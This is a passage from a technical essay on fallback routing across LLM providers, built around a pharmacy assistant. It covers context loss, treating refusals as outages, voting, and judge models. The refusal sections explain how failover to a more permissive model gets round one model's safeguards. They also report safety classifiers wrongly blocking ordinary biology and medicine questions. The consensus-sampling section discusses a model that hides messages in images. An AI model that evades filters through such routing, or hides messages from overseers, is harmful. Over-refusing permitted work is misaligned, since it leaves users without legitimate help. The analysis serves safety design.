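A customer who has told the assistant that she takes warfarin may later ask, "Is ibuprofen safe for me?" If provider A fails at that moment and the request goes to provider B, B needs the earlier message to answer safely.

ContinuityBench tests whether a backup gets that information. Pandey and Singh wrote 150 artificial conversations of 7 to 11 messages. The first message contains a fact, such as a preference for Thai food, the last is a question about it, and the messages in between are unrelated questions and answers. The first provider, running GPT-4o-mini, fails at the last message, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet takes over. Pandey and Singh ran each conversation five times, for 750 failovers in total.

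When the gateway forwarded the whole conversation, the backup recalled the fact in 744 of 750 cases (99.2%). In the other six, it left out a detail, such as the day in a date. When the gateway forwarded only the last message, the backup never recalled the fact.

The zero follows from the experiment's design, because a model that receives only "Which cuisine did I say I prefer?" lacks the information to answer. Pandey and Singh present this as the standard behavior of existing gateways, but they deliberately deleted the history in their baseline. They acknowledge that an application using OpenAI's chat format sends the full conversation with every request, and that LiteLLM forwards the identical request to the backup. An ordinary gateway would therefore pass on the history without any special feature. Pandey and Singh's employer sells a gateway that stores conversations, so it benefits if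 customers think other gateways lose them.

The 99.2% figure is also less precise than one from 750 independent trials, because the five runs used the same 150 conversations. Each run had one or two failures, and some of these may have been the same conversation failing again.

Switching providers matters more for applications that keep their history at the provider. Some APIs can store a conversation, so the application sends only the new message and an identifier. Another provider can't look up that identifier. If the first provider is down, the application can't retrieve the history unless it or the gateway has kept a copy. The same is true of files the customer uploaded to the first provider.

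A gateway that stores copies of conversations has to keep them separate. In an early version of Pandey and Singh's test software, 100 simultaneous conversations used the same store, and the proportion preserved fell to about 28% because the backup received pieces of other conversations. In a pharmacy, this kind of mix-up could give one customer advice based on another's medication and reveal private health information.

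The first model may also have relied on more than the visible messages. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history so that later steps can build on it. In March 2026, a bug deleted older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and kept doing so on every later turn. Users found Claude forgetful and repetitive, and it made odd tool choices. Switching providers in the middle of a long task could have a similar effect, because the backup model usually gets the messages without the first model's hidden reasoning.

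Forwarding the history can also pass an error to the backup. If A's model has already answered a customer that 2,000 mg is fine, B's model may accept that answer without checking it. ContinuityBench measures whether the backup recalls an earlier fact but doesn't test whether it would correct an earlier mistake.

### Pinning, testing and recording

*Pinning* means specifying an exact model version or provider so that the gateway can't substitute another. Pinning a version prevents automatic upgrades, but only until the provider retires that version. The provider can also still change the software that serves the model. For example, Anthropic's three bugs affected existing models under their usual names.

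Pinning a provider would have kept a customer's requests away from the false Maverick endpoint, but it also turns off failover to other providers of the same model. A reasonable compromise is to allow two or three providers that the pharmacy has tested. This gives up some availability diversity but makes unexpected behavior less likely.

The pharmacy can also write a separate prompt for each backup, with its own settings and thresholds, though not every gateway makes this easy. When an application uses Anthropic's format with OpenRouter, OpenRouter rejects any entry in the fallback list that contains more than a model name, such as its own answer limit or reasoning setting. The application then needs either one prompt that works acceptably on every model in the list or its own code to choose the prompt and make the second call.

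Whichever prompt it uses, the pharmacy needs *regression tests*, a fixed set of questions that it reruns after every change. It should send them through the gateway to each model and provider in the fallback chain, with the same prompt, tools and rules it uses for customers' questions. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it gives model-specific instructions only to the model they concern.

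The pharmacy would need about 1,900 test questions per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 4% error rate from a 6% one. A smaller set is enough for faults that should never occur, such as a dose rule that fails to recognize "2 g". Rare serving bugs are harder to catch. If misrouting affects 0.8% of requests at random, a 100-question test has a 45% chance of containing no misrouted requests, and even a misrouted request may still get a correct answer.

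Providers can also change a service between tests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and detected 37 suspected changes across 29 of them. The method costs an estimated $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test, but it needs the probabilities of the chosen words, which many APIs don't provide. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that uses only the output text and tests it on 131 endpoints. The pharmacy can use a monitor like this to decide when to rerun its regression tests, but not to determine whether the dosing advice has become worse.

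Finally, the pharmacy should record which model, provider and prompt version produced each answer. The model name in a response can be wrong, as with the Maverick endpoint, so the number of billed tokens is worth saving too. With these records, a pharmacy that used Sonnet 4 in August 2025 could have found every customer who received an answer from the model while the bugs were active. But it could not have identified which answers came from the faulty servers, so the pharmacists would have had to check them all.

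## When a refusal is treated as an outage

So far, the pharmacy's backup has answered only when provider A could not. A gateway can also call the backup after a *refusal*, which is a decision by a working model or a safety filter not to carry out a request. This happens if the gateway counts the refusal as an error and handles it like an outage.

Suppose a customer asks how many tablets of some medicine would be fatal. The customer may be a father whose toddler has just emptied the packet, or someone who wants to harm a relative. A's filter can't distinguish the two cases, so it blocks the question. If the gateway then sends the question to B and B answers, the answer may help the father, but it would also help someone who intends harm.

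### Which refusals a gateway can recognize

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three forms that a refusal can take in the company's own API. Other providers use similar forms.

| Form of refusal | What the gateway needs in order to recognize it |
|---|---|
| An error code, usually 400 | A way to tell content-policy errors from other rejected requests |
| Status 200 with a marker that means "refusal" | Code that reads the marker as well as the status |
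| Status 200 with an ordinary sentence declining to help | A rule, or another model, that reads the text |

The Claude API uses the marker when a *classifier*, a separate AI system that looks for misuse, stops a request. The HTTP status is still 200, so monitoring based on error rates doesn't count these refusals. In a batch, a refused request is labeled "succeeded".

Some tools can turn the marker into an error. Pydantic's *Raise Content Filter Error* describes an optional setting that does this for any response marked as filtered. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* describes a similar option in the institute's test software. Without it, a refused task typically scores zero, and the score alone doesn't show whether the model refused or tried and failed.

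Refusals written as ordinary text are the hardest to recognize. LiteLLM lets an operator add a rule that fails a call if the reply contains certain phrases. Such a rule is bound to make mistakes. For example, "I can't say whether that is safe without knowing your weight" is a good reply to a dosing question, but it looks like a refusal.

### How OpenRouter and LiteLLM handle refusals

When a filter flags a request, OpenRouter reports an error with details of the problem. If the developer has listed backup models, OpenRouter by default tries the next one instead, using the same list as for outages. A developer who adds provider B as a backup for outages therefore also sends B the requests that provider A's filter blocks, perhaps without intending to.

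LiteLLM recognizes content-policy errors from different providers and has a separate fallback list for them, so an operator can name one backup for outages and another for refusals. The refusal list is empty by default, according to LiteLLM's settings reference, but LiteLLM may then use the general fallback list for refusals, as it does for prompts that are too long when no special rule applies. An operator who wants refusals to stand would need to test for this.

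The settings reference also includes a sample configuration that treats refusals much like outages. It allows four retries after a content-policy error and puts a deployment in cooldown after more than 15 such errors. A burst of blocked requests could take a healthy deployment out of service for everyone.

### A chain is at least as permissive as its most permissive model

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant receives 1,000 requests that it ought to decline. A's model wrongly answers 50 of them and B's answers 100. If the gateway passes every refusal on, the chain declines a request only when both models do:

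$$P(\text{chain declines}) = P(\text{A declines and B declines})$$

The rate at which both models decline a request can't be higher than either model's own rate of declining. How much lower it is depends on how often the two models wrongly answer the same requests.

| How the models' lapses overlap | Harmful requests answered by A alone | Answered by the chain |
|---|---|---|
| B answers everything that A answers | 50 | 100 |
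| As often as independence predicts | 50 | 145 |
| Never | 50 | 150 |

The chain is at least as permissive as B, the more permissive model. It is even more permissive if the other model wrongly answers some requests that B refuses, so behavioral diversity weakens the safeguard here. Putting the stricter model first doesn't help, because the order affects only which model answers. Adding a third model that answers 300 of the requests would raise the total answered to at least 300, however strict the other two are.

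Ordinary failover has almost no such effect. If B answers only the 0.5% of requests that arrive during A's outages, the pair still answers about 50 of the 1,000. Refusal-triggered fallback, by contrast, gives B a chance to answer every request that A's model or filter judged harmful.

A determined person can open B's website and ask there, but many people would stop at the first refusal. It also matters to the pharmacy whether its own assistant gives the harmful answer.

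### Filters also refuse legitimate requests

The same arithmetic helps the customer when a refusal is a mistake, because a legitimate question goes unanswered only if every model in the chain refuses it.

Suppose the pharmacy gets 100,000 questions a week, of which 100 are harmful, and each model wrongly refuses 2% of the legitimate ones. With A alone, 1,998 legitimate questions go unanswered. Passing refusals to B reduces that to 40 if the two models' wrongful refusals are independent, but with the error rates from the table, it also raises the number of harmful requests answered from 5 to between 10 and 15. That could be a good trade if the additional harmful answers contain only what a search engine would find, but it would be a terrible one if any of them could help someone kill.

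Wrongful refusals can be frequent. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test from June 2026, Claude Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice exam questions (36%), while the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 8 of 15 on college medicine, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Claude Code reported each block as an error, which could halt a longer task that depended on the answer.

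Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, and the result describes the classifiers only as they were that month. Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The two figures are compatible, since most sessions don't involve biology. Anthropic had blocked almost all biology at first so that it could release the model sooner for other uses. In August it retrained the biology classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

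Independent evaluators ran into the same classifiers. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects their results:

- Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index.
- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35%.
- Vals AI reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

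Some of these refusals may have been correct, since the cybersecurity questions may have included requests the classifiers are meant to block.

Vals AI's results also show that a second model can recover much of the score lost to refusals. Fable 5 scored 55.56% on a set of graduate-level science questions when every refusal counted as a failure, and the score rose to 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions. But the substitute didn't always do as well. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards had diverted work to Opus 4.8. Those tasks may also have been harder.

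### Anthropic's fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8

Anthropic built a fallback for refusals into its own service when it launched Fable 5. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker Claude model can answer instead. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

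This partly addresses the problem of the most permissive model. The chain is more permissive by a simple count, because Opus 4.8 answers more of the flagged requests than Fable 5 does, but that count doesn't measure how harmful each answer is. Anthropic's design assumes that an answer from Opus 4.8 gives a malicious user much less help than one from Fable 5 would, and Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards. The design therefore depends on an accurate assessment of what the weaker model can do.

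The rules in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* differ from a gateway's. Only a classifier's refusal triggers the fallback. If Fable 5 is overloaded or fails with a server error, the customer gets that error, and if the fallback model is overloaded, the customer gets the original refusal. A developer can name up to three backups, but each must be on the list of *permitted targets* that Anthropic publishes for the model. At launch, the only permitted pair was Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*).

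Developers can also let Anthropic choose the backup according to the type of request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* names Opus 5 for biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, which could help a competitor copy the model, have no recommended backup, so the refusal stands. At launch, Anthropic also sent attempts to copy the model to Opus 4.8.

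The response makes the handoff visible by naming the model that answered and marking where the switch happened. Some of Fable 5's safeguards were invisible at first, but Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized within days of the launch, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). After a switch, the conversation normally stays with the weaker model for about an hour, because the flagged text is still in the history and Fable 5's classifiers would probably block it again.

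Anthropic also charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those in biology, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It limits these charges to categories where it measures few false positives. A gateway that automatically retries a refused request with the same model could accumulate these charges without getting an answer.

OpenRouter accepts a `fallbacks` list in the same format as Anthropic's, but it does the routing itself instead of using Anthropic's feature, and it also applies the list during outages and rate limits. A developer who switches an application from Anthropic to OpenRouter could therefore leave the list unchanged and get different behavior.

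Anthropic's limits on permitted targets also apply only to its own service. A gateway can respond to a refusal from Fable 5 by calling another company's model, which may be about as capable in the relevant field and have weaker filters. In that case, the argument that the backup can do less harm no longer holds.

### Choosing what happens after a refusal

The pharmacy has four main options.

| Policy | A legitimate question that A refuses | A harmful request that A refuses |
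|---|---|---|
| The refusal is final | The customer gets no answer. | The customer gets no answer. |
| Any backup may answer | B probably answers. | B may answer. |
| Only an approved backup may answer | The approved model probably answers, perhaps less well. | The approved model may answer, but its answer should do less harm. |
| A person reviews the request | A pharmacist answers, with a delay. | A pharmacist can decline or find out what is wrong. |

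Treating refusals as final makes sense where a harmful answer would do serious damage and wrongful refusals are rare. Treating them as outages and sending the request to another provider is hard to justify for a pharmacy, because the most permissive model then in effect determines whether the request is answered.

To approve a backup, the pharmacists would need to collect requests that A has refused, send them to the candidate model and mark the replies. They would count how many of the legitimate questions it answers well and how many of the harmful requests it answers at all. They can't infer either count from its refusal rate on ordinary questions. With LiteLLM, the pharmacy can then put the approved model in the list for content-policy errors and keep a different backup for outages. With OpenRouter's single list, every model has to be acceptable for refused requests too, unless the application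 handles refusals itself.

Human review allows the most judgment but takes the most work. In the weekly example, A refuses 1,998 legitimate questions and 95 harmful requests. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 70 hours a week. The pharmacy could reduce this by reviewing only certain categories or by checking each customer's credentials once. Anthropic already checks credentials for some professionals. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes verification programs through which cybersecurity and life-science organizations can apply for looser restrictions.

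In Claude's own apps, users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to edit the request or send it to a weaker model. This avoids an unexpected change of model, but it doesn't protect against a malicious user, because the user alone makes the decision.

The father whose toddler has swallowed tablets can't wait for a pharmacist to work through a queue. When a model refuses a question about an overdose, the assistant could show a fixed message with the poison helpline's number and alert a pharmacist at the same time. The message is safe to show to either customer and doesn't depend on a second model.

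## Comparing several models' answers to catch errors

In the arrangements described so far, provider B's model answers instead of provider A's. To use B's model to correct A's, the gateway has to do three things that ordinary routing does not: send the same question to both models, compare their answers, and follow a rule when the answers differ.

Suppose the pharmacy adds a third provider, C, and a comparison step. The gateway asks all three models whether the customer can take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once. A's model answers yes and the other two answer no. Under a majority rule, the customer gets a no, but if all three must agree, the gateway sends the question to a pharmacist.

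### Majority voting on a yes-or-no question

A majority vote takes in an odd number of short answers and returns the most common one. If each of three models is wrong with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

The first term covers the cases where exactly two models are wrong, and the second covers those where all three are. With *p* at 4%, the majority is wrong on 0.47% of questions, so voting removes 88% of the errors.

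Now suppose half of each model's errors are common to all three. Every model then fails on the same 2% of questions, and no vote among them can help. On the other 98%, each model has an independent error rate *r* of 0.02/0.98, or about 2.04%. The majority is wrong with probability

$$0.02 + 0.98\,\big(3r^2(1-r) + r^3\big) \approx 2.1\%$$

Voting now removes a little less than half of the errors, and adding more models with the same blind spots could never bring the error rate below 2%. The correlation between any two models' errors is about 0.49 in this example, which is within the range researchers have measured.

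The table shows both cases for 100,000 questions. It assumes that the pharmacist always answers correctly.

| | One model | Majority of three | All three must agree, or a pharmacist answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 4,000 wrong | 467 wrong | 6 wrong, 11,520 questions for the pharmacist |
| Half of the errors common | 4,000 wrong | 2,121 wrong | 2,001 wrong, 5,878 questions for the pharmacist |

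Requiring agreement nearly eliminates independent errors. When the models share errors, it catches only 120 more than the majority vote does, and the pharmacist has to review about 49 questions for each additional error caught. Most of the remaining errors never reach the pharmacist because the models agree on the same wrong answer.

#### How votes among real models turn out

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses to a prompt was better. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test in which the preferred response is known, the three models were right 92% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. It was actually right 93.3% of the time, about the same as the best single model.

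On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the majority vote was 68.0% accurate, compared with 71% for the average model. The difference is only about nine pairs and could be due to chance, but voting does lower accuracy on questions that most of the models get wrong, while raising it on questions that most get right. If two of three models get a question wrong, for example, the vote is wrong too, but a model picked at random still has a one in three chance of being right.

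A vote can also be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a panel of nine models beat its best member on only one of four datasets, by 0.2 percentage points, and trailed it by 2.5 to 6.5 points on the others. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the panel raised accuracy on one dataset by 1.3 points, because its errors largely duplicated those of other members. Giving more accurate models more weight hardly helped, as the stable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved.

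This comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because nobody can identify the best model without an answer key, and the best model differed between datasets. A pharmacy that has never tested its models could still use a vote to guard against picking the worst one. Once its pharmacists have marked a few hundred answers, it may do better with the best model alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples, such as these marked answers, to estimate the judges' accuracy, find their shared mistakes and choose a voting method before applying it to new cases.

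Software engineers have encountered the same problem. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently to one specification and ran them on a million test cases. The versions were individually reliable, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Those programs were much better suited to voting than language models are, because they had a precise specification and outputs that a computer could compare exactly.

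#### What agreement says about an answer

Developers often treat agreement as a measure of confidence. If several models give the same answer, or one model keeps giving it, the system accepts the answer without further checks.

Ding audited this practice in July 2026, mainly by asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models the same hard exam questions 50 times. Answers that a model gave more consistently were more likely to be right, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. In 77% of the results on graduate-level science questions, the full-size GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate.

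Agreement among answers can help decide where to spend more effort, but it can't establish that an answer is correct. In a simulation, stopping once the answers agreed cut the number of calls by 60% without reducing accuracy. The main audit examined agreement among a single model's own answers. It also left out models trained to reason before answering, so its 48% figure may not hold for current models.

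The panel of nine gives more direct evidence about agreement between different companies' models. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous even to people, so the rate would probably be lower for dosing questions with definite answers, but unanimity is still a poor reason to leave out a pharmacist. When the models disagreed, the majority was wrong 37% of the time, so disagreement is a good reason to involve one.

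### The price in availability, money and delay

Comparing answers requires several providers to be working at once, while failover requires only one, so comparison gives up some of the availability that a second or third provider adds. If each of three providers is up 99.5% of the time and their outages are independent, the downtime depends on how many of them must answer.

| Rule | The service stops when | Downtime per year |
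|---|---|---|
| Any one may answer | All three are down | 4 seconds |
| Two must answer | At least two are down | 39 minutes |
| All three must answer | Any one is down | 131 hours |

The last figure is three times the 44 hours the pharmacy would have with provider A alone. Shared causes of failure would raise the first two figures considerably and lower the last one slightly, because overlapping outages cover fewer hours in total.

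When one of the three providers is down, the other two can disagree, leaving no majority. If each model is wrong on 4% of yes-or-no questions and the errors are independent, this happens on 7.7% of them. The operator has to decide in advance whether the gateway should then wait, refer the question to a person or fall back on one model. Falling back keeps the assistant running but removes the check without the customer knowing.

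Three calls cost roughly three times as much as one, and using another model to compare the answers costs more. OpenRouter's *Fusion Router* estimates that a panel of three models with a judge costs four to five times as much as a single answer. Long answers and extra reasoning raise the cost further.

The models can run in parallel, but as *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) notes, a live service then has to wait for the slowest. Suppose each call has an independent 5% chance of taking more than ten seconds. If the service waits for all three models, 14% of customers wait that long. A majority vote can stop as soon as two models agree, and the second-fastest reply takes more than ten seconds only 0.7% of the time. Most customers would therefore be less exposed to slow calls than with a single model. A judge can't save time this way because it can start only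 after it has something to judge.

### Free-text answers

Customers usually want more than a yes or no, and models can word the same answer differently. If the three models write "up to 1 g", "two 500 mg tablets" and "no more than 1,000 mg", a program that counts identical texts finds three different answers and no majority.

The usual solution is to extract the part of each answer that matters and vote on that. For a question about dosage, a developer can ask each model to add a structured field with the maximum single dose in milligrams, or have another program extract the number from the text. This works for a dose, a date or a product code, but it can introduce new errors, since a model could write one dose in the text and another in the field.

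The vote then covers only the extracted part. If A's and B's models both give 1,000 mg, the gateway could send the customer A's full reply, including a claim the vote didn't check, such as that paracetamol is safe with any amount of alcohol. Checking every claim would mean splitting each reply into separate statements and matching them between models, which another language model usually does.

Answers to some requests have no part that can be extracted and compared. Two good letters to an insurer, for example, may share hardly any content, so there are no matching answers to count. An operator who wants to compare such answers needs a judge.

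### Another model as judge

A judge model receives the question and one or more answers. Depending on its instructions, it marks an answer right or wrong, picks the better answer, or lists the differences. It can process free text, which voting can't do directly, but its verdict is also a model's answer and can be wrong for the same reasons as the answers it judges.

In the pharmacists' test of 1,000 questions, A's model was wrong on 40 and B's on 60, and they gave the same wrong answer on eight. If B's model checks A's answers by comparing them with its own, it flags 32 of A's wrong answers and misses the eight that match its own. It also flags 50 of A's right answers, because its own answers to those questions were wrong.

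Comparing the answers shows where the models disagree, but something else has to determine the correct answer. If a pharmacist correctly resolves all 82 objections, the number of wrong answers drops from 40 to eight. If B's answer replaces A's whenever they differ, customers get 60 wrong answers, more than with A alone.

This comparison is a simplification, because a model may recognize a mistake in another model's answer that it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues studied the simple version by using some models' answers as the answer key for others. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared wrong answers as correct. They underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had missed themselves. Some also clearly overrated models from their own company.

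Choosing a judge from a different company isn't enough to avoid this bias. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark free-text answers from other models to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They measured how similar each judge was to each model it marked, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions:

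$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree, taking into account the probability they assign to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A value of 0 means the two models agree no more often than those independent models would.

The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects better answers, since better models also tend to resemble a good judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice versions, with 51% to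 Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

The judges were open-weight models from 2024, and similarity had a greater effect on the smaller ones. Current judges may be less biased. But Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so a stronger judge may share more of the errors it is supposed to find.

#### A judge inside the gateway

OpenRouter offers this kind of comparison in a product called Fusion Router. By default, it sends a prompt to the latest Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini Pro models, all with web search. A judge lists the points most answers share, the contradictions between answers, the points only some answers include, and what seems to be missing from all of them. The model that received the original request then writes the final answer from this list. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes a similar feature in an open-source router, for requests where several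 attempts are worth the delay.

This output is more useful to a pharmacist than a score because it shows what the models disagree about. Web search may also correct errors from the models' memory, unless they all read the same inaccurate page. But the judge treats agreement as a reason for higher confidence, so it can miss errors the models share.

The default settings also let the model that receives the request decide whether to compare answers. If it wrongly classifies the paracetamol question as easy, it can answer alone. A pharmacy that wants a comparison for all dose questions would need the OpenRouter setting that requires one for every request. By default, the judge is the same model that writes the final answer, so the pharmacy should consider choosing a different judge.

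### Consensus sampling

Voting and judging both examine answers after the models have written them. They can't detect some harms, such as a message hidden in the pixels of an ordinary-looking image or a subtle security flaw in a long program. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that relies on the probability each model assigns to an answer, so it doesn't have to recognize harmful answers.

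The operator chooses the number of models *k*, a number *s* of them that they hope are safe, and a maximum number of rounds *R*. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks one of the *k* models at random and draws an answer from it.
2. It obtains the probability that each of the *k* models would give exactly that answer.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these figures divided by the average of all *k*.

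If it hasn't accepted an answer after *R* rounds, it *abstains*, which means it returns nothing. It is unlikely to accept an answer that only one model is likely to give, because the other models' low probabilities keep the numerator small.

For the paracetamol question with three models, two of them presumed safe, the figures might look like this:

| Answer | A's model | B's model | C's model | Average of the two lowest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
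|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 90% | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 32.3% | 11% |
| "No" | 10% | 95% | 98% | 52.5% | 67.7% | 78% |

Each round has a 3.5% chance of returning "yes", a 52.5% chance of returning "no", and a 44% chance of returning neither and starting again. With five rounds, the customer gets "yes" 6.1% of the time and no answer 1.6% of the time. Picking a model at random would give "yes" 32% of the time, but a simple vote using one answer from each model would give "yes" 6.2% of the time, so the more elaborate method gains almost nothing on a question this short.

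#### The guarantee and its assumptions

What consensus sampling adds is a proof. For any set of harmful answers, including ones nobody has thought of, the chance of returning one satisfies

$$P(\text{harmful}) \le R \times \text{the average risk of the } s \text{ safest models}$$

The operator doesn't need to know which models are safe, and the others can behave in any way. The factor *R* appears because each extra round is another chance for a harmful answer to get through.

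The guarantee is therefore useful only for harms that the safe models almost never cause. If two of three models each have a one in a million chance of hiding a message, ten rounds keep the risk below one in 100,000. If two models each have a 4% chance of giving a wrong dose, the same guarantee allows a risk of up to 40%. The actual rate could be much lower, but the proof wouldn't establish that. The guarantee also gives no protection if all the models are unsafe on the same question. Kalai and colleagues point out that some prompts designed to get around safeguards work on many models, and they expect the method to be more useful against a fault planted in only one model.

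Fewer rounds mean less risk but more abstention. The chance of abstaining is

$$(1-Z)^R$$

where *Z* is the chance that a single round returns an answer. It depends on *overlap*, the extent to which the models assign probability to the same answers. For three models of which two are safe, an overlap of 20% between the safe ones keeps abstention below $0.9^R$. That is 35% for ten rounds.

The algorithm would abstain almost every time on long free text, because the overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the answer. Two models may both advise waiting six hours between doses, but either one is extremely unlikely to produce the other's exact paragraph. The algorithm suits yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and other tightly specified outputs. The pharmacy could apply it to a dose field but not to a whole reply.

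It also needs access that rival providers may not give. The gateway needs the probability that each provider's model would produce text written by another model, and many APIs don't return probabilities even for their own model's words. This probability is harder to calculate for models that reason before they answer, since countless chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer.

The published experiment avoids these obstacles. It used an open image model for two ordinary sources and a third that hid a fictitious credit card number in each picture. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, as two companies' models can't be expected to.

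A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), removes abstention with a method that records acceptance probabilities whenever a sampling attempt fails. To make the answers safer, a separate step identifies models that seem unsafe for a task and excludes them from the decision. Never abstaining makes sense for a service that must always answer, but a pharmacy may prefer the original version because an abstention can send the question to a pharmacist.

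### Different models or one strong model asked several times

A simpler way to get several answers is to ask the best model repeatedly. This loses the differences between models but avoids adding weaker ones, and trials have produced conflicting results about which matters more.

The best-known result against mixing models comes from *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025). In a mixture of agents, several models propose answers and another model combines them into a single reply. Li and colleagues compared combining six proposals from six different models with combining six from the strongest of those models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare replies with reference answers, combining proposals from different models scored 59.1, while combining proposals from the strongest model scored 65.7. On their own, the strongest model scored 53.1 and the weakest 25.4.

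Tests with three specialized models had a similar result. Repeating the best model for each task beat all 13 mixtures on general knowledge, code reasoning and mathematics. On a combined task designed to favor mixtures, only two mixtures did better, by 0.17% and 0.35%. More than 200 further experiments confirmed that quality and variety both help, but results depended especially on quality. The models are old, and the large quality gaps between them put mixing at a disadvantage. Testing three leading models of similar quality would be fairer.

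*Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) also found little benefit from mixing models. It had a group of GPT models and a group of Llama models each vote on answers, and the vote mostly scored between the group's best and worst members. Combining one model's answers to several interpretations of the same question usually scored close to the best single interpretation or above it. Each group's models came from a single developer, so the paper doesn't test mixing models from different companies.

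Other trials support combining different models. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) ran the same multi-round procedure on a mixed group and on its best member alone, and attributes the improvement to the mixture. On AIME 2025, the group's best round scored 82.5% with a voting rule that requires more credits for each repeated vote for the same answer, and 78.3% without it. *Best-of-∞* (2025) combines models using weights calculated to make the best use of each one's strengths, whereas a plain vote counts weak and strong models equally.

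Asking a strong model the same question repeatedly also has limits. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) took up to 20 answers per question from Gemini 2.5 models. Accuracy rose by only 0.4% on one test and 1.6% on another, while the cost rose almost in proportion to the number of answers. The gains were small because a strong model gives the same answer most of the time.

Using several models can help catch errors even if their combined answer is no better than the best model's. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models. Disagreement between the models helped identify unreliable answers in a way that extra answers from one model did not. The five models took about 78 seconds on five processors, but 392 seconds on one processor, compared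 with 244 seconds for ten answers from one model.

This last result matters more to the pharmacy than the average scores because the pharmacy has to decide which answers to send to a pharmacist. One model asked ten times would probably repeat its approval of 2,000 mg. If the second model is much weaker than the first, the gateway can use it only to flag the first model's answers, not to overrule them.

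Choosing among conflicting answers remains difficult. *RE-PRESENT* (2026) tested two mixed groups of models on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. A program trained to predict which model was right did only slightly better than simply combining the answers, although always choosing correctly would have scored far higher. Collecting further evidence about the competing answers improved accuracy. If two models give different doses for a drug, re-examining the question or checking the drug's label may therefore help more than a better method of combining the original answers.

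### Checks that don't rely on another model

A different kind of check can catch a mistake that every model makes. The rule against single doses above 1,000 mg would have blocked Tuesday's answer even if all three models had approved it.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | The drug and dose in a reply | Pass or block | It can't read the dose, or nobody wrote a rule for the danger. |
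| Database | The drug in a reply and the customer's prescriptions | Any known interactions | The record is incomplete, for example because the customer bought ibuprofen elsewhere. |
| Test | A program and sample inputs | Pass or fail | The program fails on inputs that the tests don't include. |
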